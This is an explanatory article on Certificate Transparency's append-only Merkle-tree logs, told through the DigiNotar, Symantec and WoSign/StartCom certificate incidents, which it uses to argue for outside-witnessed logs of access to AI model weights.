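# Certificate Transparency as a model for outside-witnessed logs of access to AI model weights

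## How an append-only log works and who checks it

Certificate Transparency is a system of publicly readable logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Engineers call the logs append-only because operators can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence that outsiders can detect. Three Google engineers published the design in 2013, and Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject public certificates that lack a log operator's signed promise to record them. The design also suits other records, particularly those their keeper might later want to edit, such as an AI developer's record of who has read or copied its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

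### Certificates, and the break-in at DigiNotar

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, it needs some assurance that the cryptographic key at the other end belongs to the bank and not to someone on the network in between. A certificate provides this assurance. It is a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain, signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organization that browsers trust to make such statements. Browser and operating-system makers each run a root program to decide which CAs their software trusts. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Chrome may remove a CA that breaks the rules from its list of trusted CAs, or keep it on the list but limit which of its certificates the browser accepts. Misissuance means issuing a certificate without the domain owner's permission or against the rules for CAs.

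This arrangement is weak because any trusted CA can certify any website. A bank gains little by choosing its own CA carefully, since a CA on another continent can also sign a certificate for the bank's domain, and browsers will accept it. Before Certificate Transparency, the bank would probably never have learned of a false certificate, because attackers sent it only to the people they wanted to deceive, and those people's browsers gave no warning.

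In 2011 this happened on a large scale at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. The security firm Fox-IT investigated, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the sequence. An intruder got into the company's outer web servers on 17 June, reached the network segment that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, only because someone had repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the back-office records. They revoked the certificates they found, brought in an outside security firm, and by the end of the month believed they had dealt with the problem.

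They had missed at least one certificate, which covered every address under google.com, and for weeks an attacker used it to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian, but warned that this was only a very rough guide to the number of users. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a warning from Chrome on a Google support forum. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates on top of the standard ones. DigiNotar's staff couldn't find the certificate's serial number in their management software, so they had to create a second certificate with the same number to revoke the first. Most browser makers dropped the company within days, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt.

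DigiNotar kept its logs on the eight CA servers that the intruder had taken over. It had no separate log server, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The CA software could verify a signature on its log files, and two files failed that check. The files that passed could still be incomplete, because an intruder with full administrative rights could have restored an earlier version or stopped the logging service. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. They considered suspicious entries in these logs weak evidence that something had happened, and they did not treat a lack of such entries as evidence that nothing had.

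### From a newspaper notice to a public log

Computer scientists had been working on records of this kind for twenty years by then. In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) asked how to prove that a digital file existed on a given date, when files can be changed without a trace. One of their solutions used hash functions, which turn any input into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the input gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same one. Haber and Stornetta linked the hashes of successive documents into a chain, so that inserting a document into the middle would change every later link.

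The company Surety has used a hash chain to time-stamp documents since 1995 and has printed the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). The newspaper matters as much as the chain because Surety could alter its records and recompute the chain, but could not change the hash printed in copies held by libraries.

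A chain is slow to check because the checker may have to read all of it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* replaced the chain with a tree. They estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million; their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

Crosby and Wallach also distrusted the log's keeper from the start, and had in mind insiders with high-level access who might want to rewrite the record. Earlier designs mostly assumed that the keeper was honest until somebody broke in, and tried to protect whatever the log had recorded before then. The DigiNotar breach fits that assumption. Dishonest insiders are harder to guard against, and they are the relevant threat for a company that logs its own conduct.

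*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the standard also known as RFC 6962, adopts essentially the same tree for certificates. A second version exists, but browsers still build on the first, according to *Certificate Transparency*, MDN's reference page for web developers.

### A tree of four entries, then eight

The log is structured as a Merkle tree. For a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is always 32 bytes long, to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so h1 and h2 give h12, and h3 and h4 give h34. Hashing h12 and h34 together gives a single top hash, T4, which depends on every byte of all four entries.

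The operator signs T4 together with the log's size and the time. This signed statement is a checkpoint, which Certificate Transparency calls a signed tree head. Under the standard, the operator puts a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

When four more entries arrive, the operator builds a tree of the same shape over them, with h5678 as its top hash, and joins the two trees. The old top hash, T4, is unchanged and is now at the top of the new tree's left half.

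```
                       T8
               /                \
            T4                    h5678
          /     \               /      \
       h12       h34         h56        h78
      /   \     /   \       /   \      /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6    h7   h8
```

Suppose someone has the checkpoint for T8 and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator sends three hashes, h4, h12 and h5678, which together are called an inclusion proof. The checker hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get T4, and combines T4 with h5678. If the result equals the T8 in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. The checker learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries, which matters for logs that must stay confidential.

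A different person kept the old checkpoint, which contains T4, and now receives the new one. The operator sends them one hash, h5678, as a consistency proof, so they can check that the new log still contains the old one unaltered. The checker combines h5678 with T4 and compares the result with T8. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged and the operator has only added to them. The proof is this short because four is a power of two, which makes T4 a complete piece of the larger tree. Going from three entries to eight takes four hashes (h3, h4, h12 and h5678), because the checker has to rebuild the old top hash from parts before rebuilding the new one.

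Next, let the operator cheat. After signing T4, the operator rewrites entry 2. Its hash changes from h2 to h2′, so h12 becomes h12′, T4 becomes T4′ and T8 becomes T8′. The operator signs a new checkpoint with T8′ in it. The person holding the old checkpoint asks for a consistency proof, and the operator has to produce some value x for which

hash(T4, x) = T8′.

But T8′ is already the hash of a different pair, T4′ and h5678, so any x that worked would give two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output. The design assumes, as Crosby and Wallach do, that nobody can find such a pair. Sending the honest value h5678 does not help, because it leads to T8 and the signed checkpoint contains T8′. The operator can only send a proof that fails or send nothing. If the operator had also signed the true T8, its position would be worse, because it would have signed two different hashes for a log of size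 eight, and anyone can verify those signatures without trusting the person who shows them.

All of this works only if someone outside has kept T4. An operator who holds the only copies of the old checkpoints can rebuild the whole tree around the altered entry, sign it again, and issue inclusion and consistency proofs that pass verification. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. They assumed at least one incorruptible auditor and required anyone who added an event to send the resulting checkpoint to the auditors at once, before the operator could persuade that person to help change the record.

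The proofs stay small as the log grows. An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and a tree with N entries has about log2(N) levels. A log of eight entries needs three hashes, and a log of a billion needs 30. At 32 bytes each, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes, less than a page of plain text. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. An outsider can therefore check that the operator has not rewritten a very large log using little data and computation, though reading the entries takes more of both.

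### How a certificate gets into the log

Google's engineers settled for a guarantee that a log operator can give immediately, though it is weaker than an inclusion proof. If browsers demanded an inclusion proof with every certificate, websites would have to wait for the log operator to publish a new tree. If a log operator published one new tree a day, a website would wait twelve hours on average for its certificate, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), and up to a full day. CAs now issue certificates in seconds.

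The CA begins with a precertificate, which contains everything that will be in the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and sends it to several logs. Under the standard, misissuing a precertificate counts as misissuing the certificate, so the CA is committed once it signs. Each log operator checks that the chain of signatures leads back to a CA the log accepts, which keeps out spam and identifies who is answerable for the entry. The operator then returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay. Chrome allows up to 24 hours for logs of the original type but requires a minute or less for logs of a newer type, as DeBlasio (2025) announced for the Chrome team in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*.

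The CA copies the SCTs into the final certificate and delivers it to the website. The process was deliberately designed so that the website's owner doesn't need to know about it. Educated Guesswork points out that logging made work for the CAs without benefiting them, since it didn't stop an attacker from getting a false certificate from a different CA. Google got the CAs to adopt logging by making it easy and then by threatening, in effect, to make Chrome reject the certificates of any CA that refused.

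A browser that receives the certificate first checks the signatures leading back to a CA it trusts. It then checks the SCTs, using the public keys of the logs it recognizes. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and in either case the logs must have at least two different operators. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. Apple has its own minimum for Safari, and Firefox has enforced logging on desktop computers since version 135. Chrome stops enforcing its rule when its list of logs has not been updated for 70 days, so that an outdated browser does not reject certificates from logs missing from its list.

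For years a CA could issue an unlogged certificate if the customer accepted that Chrome would reject it. Since 15 June 2026, Google's root program has required every CA on Chrome's list to log each precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert, a large American CA unconnected with DigiNotar, stopped letting customers opt out of logging on 1 June, as its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* explains.

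The browser does not verify that the certificate is in the log. It relies on the SCT, which is the log operator's promise to add the certificate. The browser could check by fetching an inclusion proof from the log, but the request would tell the log operator which site the user was visiting. So a dishonest CA working with two dishonest log operators could, in principle, produce a certificate that browsers accept but that never appears in any log.

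Chrome partly remedies this by checking a small share of connections under its default settings. It looks up whether Google already knows of the SCT, using a method that hides which SCT it is looking up. If Google should have seen the certificate but has not, the browser uploads it. Educated Guesswork objects that this makes Google the guarantor of a system that was meant to work without one. That seems fair, though the sampling does create a real risk of exposure for log operators who break their promises on a widely used certificate.

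### Who checks what

Four parties do the routine work, and each of them leaves something unchecked.

| Party | What it does | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Confirms that the applicant controls the domain, submits the precertificate, puts the SCTs in the certificate | Whether the log operators keep their promises |
| Log operator | Confirms that the submission comes from an accepted CA, signs SCTs and checkpoints, answers requests for proofs | Whether the domain's owner wanted the certificate |
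| Monitor | Reads every entry, rebuilds the top hash, looks for certificates that should not exist | Anything that never reached the log |
| Browser | Verifies the CA's signature and the SCTs | Whether the certificate is in the log |

The monitor is the easiest party to overlook because users never interact with it. As Laurie and colleagues describe it, a monitor fetches the current checkpoint, verifies the signature, downloads all the entries, and confirms that they produce the top hash in the checkpoint. It then waits for the checkpoint to change and does the same with the new entries. A monitor that does not want to store the entire log can drop the old entries and rely on consistency proofs. The monitor must also decide whether each entry is legitimate, because proofs can't establish this. Only the owner of a domain really knows which certificates it asked for, so a monitor has to work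 for the owner or at least know what the owner expects.

Google, in turn, checks the logs that Chrome accepts. At the end of 2023, these came from only six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia, several of which are CAs themselves. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, before admitting a log, Google tests that it is append-only and looks the same from every point of view, and keeps querying it afterwards. The second property needs its own test because an operator could show different histories to different parties, an attack called a split view. Google can remove a log from Chrome at any time and for any reason.

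No one in the table prevents a CA from issuing a false certificate, but the logs limit how long it can stay hidden. If the log operators are honest, that limit is the maximum merge delay. If browsers had required SCTs in 2011, they would have refused the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate unless it came with SCTs. With SCTs, it would have appeared in a public log within a day, and Google could have found it there if anyone at Google was looking. Instead, seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and the post on the support forum. The standard by Laurie and colleagues does not cover what happens after a discovery and refers readers to existing business arrangements. In practice, the root program is the arrangement that matters, because its operator can put a CA out of business.

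### The same structure for model weights

RAND (2024), the American policy research organization, identified model weights as the part of an AI system most worth guarding against theft. The weights are the product of everything that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which can perhaps be inferred from the weights. The developer's usage limits and monitoring no longer apply. RAND also observed that most everyday uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to its full weights, so a developer can route those uses through narrow interfaces.

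A weight-access log is a record of each time a person or program reads, copies, moves or decrypts model weights. An entry might show which engineer's account copied which model to which server at 02:14 on a Sunday. The volume of entries should not make it hard to keep such a log in a Merkle tree. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, and about six times as many when other machines did the signing.

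The people who run such a log may have a reason to alter it. An administrator might want to hide a copy of the weights made for a friend, or a company might want to hide a theft from its regulator or investors. If whoever controls the log edited last month's entries, outsiders might not know.

A Merkle tree alone does not stop an administrator from rewriting the log. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) used an RFC 6962-type tree on a user's own computer to record the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for the user. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proofs were 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as small as the theory predicts. Zhang concedes, however, that someone with full administrative rights over the machine could stop the program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. A developer that kept its weight-access log in a Merkle tree and the log's checkpoints in its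 own data centre would be no better protected against its own administrators.

An outsider would detect the edit if they already held a checkpoint from before it. Witnesses are outside parties who make sure that someone holds such a checkpoint, and they co-sign a new one only if it extends the last one they signed. Even witnesses can protect only what the developer's systems recorded, because an access that was never logged creates no inconsistency between checkpoints.

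## Symantec's unauthorized certificates, 2015–2017

Staff and business partners of Symantec, an American security company, issued unauthorized certificates, mostly for testing. DigiNotar, by contrast, had issued false certificates because an intruder had taken over its servers. Symantec had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also sold certificates under the names Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2015 it accounted for more than 30% of all valid website certificates. Outsiders discovered unauthorized certificates through the public logs that year and again in 2017, and after the second case the browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

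### A precertificate for google.com

At about 19:20 GMT on 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in Certificate Transparency logs run by Google and DigiCert. Symantec told Google that the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to believe that it had put any users at risk.

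The precertificate was in the logs only because it was for an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, for which a CA checks the organization's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since 1 January 2015 but did not yet require logging for ordinary ones. Symantec later admitted to six unauthorized certificates for Google, and its report describes only this one as logged. If the testers had not included an EV certificate, Google might never have learned of the other five.

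### The count keeps changing

On 2 October Symantec published its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015). It listed 23 unauthorized test certificates: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera, and ten for three unnamed organizations. Symantec said that its staff had reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995, and called the review exhaustive. At the start of the report, Symantec said it "first discovered" the problem on 18 September, but further down it described what it did "upon notification".

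Google's engineers compared the report with the logs and found several more questionable certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) says this took "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". On 6 October they sent their findings to the other root programs for independent verification. Symantec reopened its investigation on 8 October. On 12 October it reported another 164 certificates across 76 domain owners, and thousands more for unregistered domains.

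Sources disagree on the last of these figures. Symantec first gave it as 3,073, according to *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015), a post to the public mailing list of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The next day Symantec lowered it to 2,548. Sleevi's post gives 2,458, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped. The 164 was also doubtful, because Rob Stradling, a researcher at the rival CA Comodo, counted 184 different certificates in Symantec's published list.

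The certificates for unregistered domains were the least serious, since those domains had no owners to impersonate. Industry rules had allowed such certificates until April 2014, and Symantec had failed to update its testing policy when the rules changed. Mozilla added only the 164 certificates for registered domains to Firefox's blocklist.

Sleevi was more concerned that a CA could not establish the extent of its own problem after a warning and an audit. Google showed that the "final" report was incomplete without access to Symantec's internal records. A regulator could check an AI developer's account of a weight theft in the same way if it could read the log's entries and not just its checkpoints. But the public logs could not provide the full count because most ordinary certificates were not in them. The 164 came from Symantec's second search of its own records.

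### Did the certificates leave the lab?

In its defence, Symantec said that the test certificates had never left its laboratories or its test machine, that no user had ever seen one, and that its testing tool had destroyed the private keys. A browser accepts a connection only if the server proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in its certificate. If the keys no longer existed, nobody could have used the certificates to impersonate anyone. Symantec also said that logging the google.com precertificate had made it detectable but not usable.

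Stradling tested the first part of this claim. He looked up the serial numbers on Symantec's list in crt.sh, a search engine for the logs, and in records Comodo had collected by crawling websites. Several certificates besides the google.com one turned up in the logs. The crawler records showed two others in use on websites, one in June 2011 and one in January 2013. Neither had been in any known log until Stradling submitted them. Another participant, Charles Reiss, found a web server still presenting a certificate from the list.

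Symantec replied that the certificates on live websites were legitimate. The owner of the domain that Reiss had found had authorized its certificate, which Symantec said it had listed only for completeness. Symantec described the two in Comodo's crawler records as properly issued, and said that its staff had logged some of the others during internal testing. If so, Symantec's second report had included authorized certificates, after its first had missed unauthorized ones. Nobody on the mailing list pointed to an unauthorized test certificate that a website had used.

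Gervase Markham of Mozilla suggested a charitable reading, that Symantec meant the private keys had never left the lab. That may well be true, but a log cannot confirm it, because it contains certificates but doesn't show who holds the keys. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a case file that Symantec checked for accuracy, stated that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys, and that it was unclear how the claim that no certificates had left the network could be true.

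Google therefore demanded an outside audit as well as more logging. The auditors were to assess whether the tool had exposed private keys to employees, whether employees could have used it to get a certificate for a key they controlled, and whether Symantec's internal audit logs were reasonably protected against modification, deletion and tampering. Auditors who relied on those logs to answer the first two questions would need some assurance that the logs were protected. Google also required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, or risk warnings in Google's products. Sleevi argued that logging ordinary certificates might have revealed the problem sooner.

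Mozilla adopted the main demands, and Symantec fired three employees. In April 2016 Wilson recorded in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs* that the accounting firm Deloitte had analysed the roughly 2.18 million Symantec certificates active on 3 November 2015. Deloitte had examined the documents for the riskiest certificates by hand and sampled the rest. Wilson's notes contain no finding on the private keys. Wilson also noted that Symantec had issued a few new test certificates because its new check on domain names ran only after signing. Symantec moved the check, and Wilson marked the matter as resolved.

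### The trail to CrossCert

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate-management company SSLMate, posted a new set of suspicious certificates to Mozilla's mailing list. Symantec's policy manager, Medin, wrote that Ayer had found about 270 certificates in the logs, from several CAs, with "test" or "example" in the fields that identify the holder (*Symantec Response T*, 2017). Ayer told SearchSecurity that 108 of Symantec's certificates were bad (*Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*). Nine covered at least one unvalidated domain, and the other 99 contained an unvalidated company name. Some were for example.com, a domain assigned to the internet's naming body, ICANN, which told Ayer that it had not authorized them (iTnews, *Symantec in another bogus digital certs blunder*, 2017).

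Symantec itself counted 127 certificates, including 21 expired ones from 2010 to 2012. It had issued the others since 14 July 2016, after Google's deadline for it to log every new certificate. Chrome did not yet require this of most CAs, so the penalty for the first incident helped to expose the second. Still, the earliest of the recent certificates was six months old by the time of Ayer's post.

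A search for a word like "test" produces leads that someone has to check. DigiCert ran a similar search and sent the results to other CAs, but its representative withdrew most of them within minutes. Rowley (2017) explained in *Test Certificates* that the list included certificates labeled "For testing purpose only", which the rules permit. The remaining results were test certificates that Verizon had issued improperly.

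The logs showed that Symantec had issued the certificates, but not which partner had handled them. Symantec's own records showed that CrossCert, a South Korean company, had handled all 127. CrossCert was one of four registration authorities, partners that checked applicants' identities for Symantec and could have certificates issued in Symantec's name. Symantec (2017) said that no one could tell from a certificate whether CrossCert's staff had issued it. A weight-access log would have the same limitation if its entries named a shared service account rather than the contractor using it.

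Symantec (2017) reported, a week after Ayer's post, that CrossCert had started offering certificates that let customers test whether software would accept Symantec's root certificates before they bought more. CrossCert put "test" in the organization field so that customers could tell these certificates apart. Symantec's software flagged the word and blocked most of the orders, but CrossCert's managers overrode the flags. Symantec's internal logs recorded the overrides, but Symantec told outsiders who asked that nobody reviewed those records. It had also excluded its partners from the retraining after the 2015 incident, on the grounds that they had no access to the testing tool involved.

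To check whether its partners followed the rules, Symantec relied on audits that the partners commissioned. Ernst & Young's Korean firm had sampled 25 certificates and given CrossCert a clean report for the year to June 2016. CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates outside the years that the audit covered, either before June 2012 or after June 2016.

The logs also helped expose a flaw in the audit. Someone on Mozilla's list compared the issuing CAs named in the audit report with those named in the certificates Ayer had found, and 15 certificates came from two issuing CAs missing from the report. Symantec confirmed that it had authorized CrossCert to use both. According to Symantec, the auditors first blamed CrossCert for an incomplete list, then later said that CrossCert had cut the audit's scope to save money.

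The other partners' audits should have raised doubts much earlier. The auditor of Certsuperior, in Mexico, found that inadequately trained people were issuing certificates and that untrusted staff had access to the system. Certisur, in Argentina, had apparently never been audited against the industry's baseline rules. By 12 February Symantec had decided to end the programme and check the partners' past work.

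### 127 certificates or 30,000

On 23 March 2017 Google announced that the number of misissued certificates had grown from a reported 127 to at least 30,000 as its engineers questioned Symantec. The next day Symantec called Google's claims "exaggerated and misleading", put the number at 127, and said that no consumer had been harmed. The blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces Symantec's statement in full.

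The figure of 30,000 probably came from counts in Mozilla's case file. CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates that were due for revalidation, and the other three partners had issued more than 20,000. *Google distrusts Symantec for mis-issuing 30,000 HTTPS certs* (Mitchell, 2017) quotes Florian Weimer, who thought the 127 certificates could be identified from the logs but most of the 30,000 could not. This makes sense, because a certificate with a correct domain and company name looks the same whether or not anyone checked those details.

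Google's figure is best read as the number of certificates whose checks were in doubt. Calling them all misissued went beyond the public evidence, particularly for the 20,000. Symantec said it had found no problems with those, but it relied on the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable. The evidence against CrossCert's certificates was stronger because Symantec itself had confirmed gaps in the company's validation records.

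But the figure of 127 didn't cover the whole problem either, because it began with a search for two words, which would miss any bad certificate that contained neither. When Symantec's auditor, KPMG, scanned CrossCert's certificates, it found 12 more that looked suspicious.

### Chrome withdraws its trust

Browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within days, but Symantec was too large to drop that quickly. Its certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox performed, though Google noted that busy sites inflated the figure. In March Google proposed that Chrome, over six versions, cut the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine. It also wanted Chrome to stop showing company names for Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year.

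Some website owners protested that Google was punishing customers for their supplier's mistakes. One suggested that Google make Symantec redo its checks under audit. Others answered that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nobody can rely on anything it has issued. The customers' complaint was reasonable, because they had done nothing wrong and would have to do much of the work.

By the end of July the parties had agreed on a different plan, which Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out that September. Independently run systems would take over issuing certificates by 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and Chrome 70, due that October, would reject all certificates from Symantec's old systems. The plan exempted a few separately operated and audited CAs under Symantec's roots, including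 one run by Google and one by Apple. Mozilla scheduled matching steps for Firefox, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome phased out trust in the certificates.

The first cut-off, 1 June 2016, was also the date from which Symantec had to log every certificate. According to Chromium's page, the earlier certificates were the most at risk, probably partly because outsiders could search far more thoroughly for certificates issued after logging became mandatory. A cut-off like this depends on the CA dating its certificates honestly, and the Chinese CA WoSign had recently backdated some of its own.

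Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and roughly 30% of DigiCert's stock, rather than rebuild its systems while another company issued certificates on its behalf. It had paid VeriSign $1.28 billion for the business in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. The two prices do not show how much the scandal cost, because much of DigiCert's payment was in stock. DigiCert (2017) announced the completion of the sale on 31 October.

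Disclosure alone had few consequences for Symantec. Its audits for 2015 had reported that unauthorized employees could issue certificates and that staff had failed to review system logs. Mozilla received those audits and raised no objection at the time. Ayer could find and publish bad certificates, but he had no power over Symantec. Google could make Chrome reject Symantec's certificates without a court order or Symantec's agreement on how many were bad, and a public website has little use for a certificate that Chrome rejects.

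## WoSign and StartCom's backdated certificates, 2016

In 2016 WoSign, a Chinese CA, issued certificates with a start date of 20 December 2015 so that browsers would accept a kind of signature that the industry had banned in certificates issued from 1 January 2016. WoSign denied this until outsiders had gathered evidence from the public logs and the certificates themselves. Google had caught Symantec by finding certificates that should not have existed, but WoSign's customers had presumably asked for theirs, so the investigators had to establish when WoSign had signed them. For most of the certificates, they had no direct proof of the date.

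### A date that the CA writes itself

A CA signs a hash of the certificate, and for years CAs computed that hash with SHA-1, which had become too weak by the mid-2010s. Anyone who could construct two certificates with the same hash could transfer the CA's signature from a harmless one to a false one. In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on baseline rules, banned new SHA-1 certificates starting 1 January 2016. CAs were to use SHA-256 instead.

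The ban caused trouble for companies with old equipment that could not handle SHA-256. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay asked for an exception for eight certificates. After a public discussion, the browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, attended the industry meeting about the request, so he knew how seriously browser makers took the ban.

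A dishonest CA could get around the SHA-1 ban more easily by backdating certificates. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later, but the CA chooses the start date. As Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* points out, nothing in the cryptography ties that date to the moment of signing. A CA could therefore keep selling SHA-1 certificates throughout 2016 by giving them start dates in December 2015.

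### A certificate from the wrong year

The Dutch security company Computest came across the backdating by accident in June 2016 while testing StartEncrypt, a new tool from the Israeli CA StartCom that obtained certificates automatically. Computest's *StartEncrypt* (2016) describes flaws that let an attacker get certificates for google.com or dropbox.com. For example, the applicant could choose which file StartCom checked as proof of control over a website, and the check followed redirects to other sites.

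Computest's *StartCom is in trouble* (2016) reports that the researchers later went back over their test data and also found a WoSign certificate with a SHA-1 signature and a start date of 20 December 2015. Christiaan Ottow of Computest explained on Mozilla's mailing list on 1 July that each request to StartCom's service contained a number that selected the issuing certificate authority. The default, 2, produced a StartCom certificate, and changing it to 1 produced one from WoSign.

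In *WoSign issued SHA-1 SSL certs and backdated the issuance date*, WoSign told Wilson that it had issued two such certificates to Computest, on 23 and 28 June. It attributed this to a bug in code that it said it had stopped using on 20 December. Mozilla wondered how StartCom could still run code that WoSign had abandoned.

### Six certificates with SCTs

Markham (2016) opened a public case on 24 August with *Incidents involving the CA WoSign*. Mozilla then listed the CA's known and suspected failures in *CA/WoSign Issues*, and Thijs Alkemade of Computest supplied much of the analysis there of other suspicious certificates. Six of these certificates were EV certificates, for which Chrome would display the company's name only if they had SCTs, the log operators' dated promises to record them.

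All six certificates had a start date of 20 December 2015, China time. Three contained SCTs from 31 December, and the others had SCTs from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016. Because a CA adds the SCTs before it signs the final certificate, WoSign signed the one with the 18 January SCT on that day at the earliest, four weeks after its start date. The SCTs prove a breach of the ban for only three of the six, since WoSign could have signed the other three on 31 December.

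Mozilla also checked whether such gaps were normal. WoSign had issued 898 EV certificates with SCTs, most with a gap of less than three hours between the start date and the SCT. Apart from these six, none had a gap of more than 51 hours.

### The remaining suspects

Mozilla suspected 62 certificates, including Computest's two. Each had a start date of 20 December 2015 and expired at the end of 29 December 2016, China time. WoSign had used the same expiry date for hundreds of other SHA-1 certificates since May 2015. Nearly all of those had start dates on Chinese working days and start times in office hours, with a visible lunch break, which suggests that an employee approved each one by hand. But 20 December was a Sunday, and the start times of the 62 were scattered across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it far more likely that the date was false than that WoSign's staff had worked through that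 day and night to approve an unprecedented number of requests.

The evidence for how long the backdating lasted was weaker. Many of the suspect certificates had a counterpart for the same domain, signed with SHA-256 and dated 2016. For congfubao.com, the SCTs in the two certificates were 17 seconds apart, so WoSign had probably issued both on 5 January. If it had issued the other pairs together too, the backdating continued until at least June. Andrew Ayer objected that the two certificates behind the June date had different keys. Markham (2016) replied in *WoSign and StartCom* that the pairing was only a conjecture about how long the practice had lasted, and that the case did not depend on it.

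An early version of Mozilla's list of failures, *CA/WoSign Issues* (2016), also drew on Alkemade's study of a log that WoSign itself ran. The log's entries were roughly in date order up to 31 December 2015, and the next 64 certificates were all dated 20 December. This order would suggest backdating if WoSign had logged each certificate as it issued it. But a log preserves the order in which certificates arrive, and a CA can submit old ones late. The argument no longer appears on Mozilla's page.

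In its "final" report of 16 September, WoSign (2016) considered 64 suspect certificates and admitted misissuing eight, the six with SCTs and Computest's two, all of which it blamed on software bugs. It described the other 56 as normal orders, and said that some customers had come back months later for a SHA-256 certificate. It also quoted an email of 30 December 2015 in which Wang told staff to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, with "NO EXCEPTION". WoSign thus admitted to exactly those certificates that an outsider could date independently, and to none for which Mozilla had only inference.

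### StartCom's new owner

WoSign had also concealed its purchase of StartCom, which it had wholly owned since 1 November 2015 through intermediaries in the UK and Hong Kong. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed the ownership for Mozilla from company documents. Mozilla's policy requires CAs to disclose a change of ownership. WoSign first denied that the rule applied, then in September 2016 announced that it had made "an equity investment".

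StartCom's certificates suggested that the two companies shared more than an owner. StartCom closed its website for an upgrade from 18 to 22 December 2015. From then on, its serial numbers were the same length as WoSign's and had the same unusual pattern of always starting with a digit from 1 to 6. StartCom had also been issuing fewer certificates on Fridays and Saturdays, the weekend in Israel, but now issued fewer on Saturdays and Sundays.

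The most telling certificate belonged to Tyro, an Australian payments company. Its old SHA-1 certificate, from Symantec's GeoTrust brand, expired on 7 June 2016, and GeoTrust had already issued a SHA-256 replacement. On 8 June, a SHA-1 certificate for Tyro from StartCom appeared in the logs with a start date of 20 December 2015, during StartCom's shutdown.

The log entry showed only that the certificate existed by 8 June, which did not prove backdating. StartCom could have issued it in December and someone could have logged it later. But then Tyro would have bought it six months early, from a CA it had never used, and left it idle until its old certificate was about to expire. Participants in the discussion Markham had started also found a notice to Tyro's customers, published on 2 June, warning that its new certificate would not work on older versions of Windows XP. Tyro was unlikely to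 have sent that warning if it already had a SHA-1 certificate. Mozilla concluded that StartCom had used WoSign's backdating system to help a customer avoid the public exception process.

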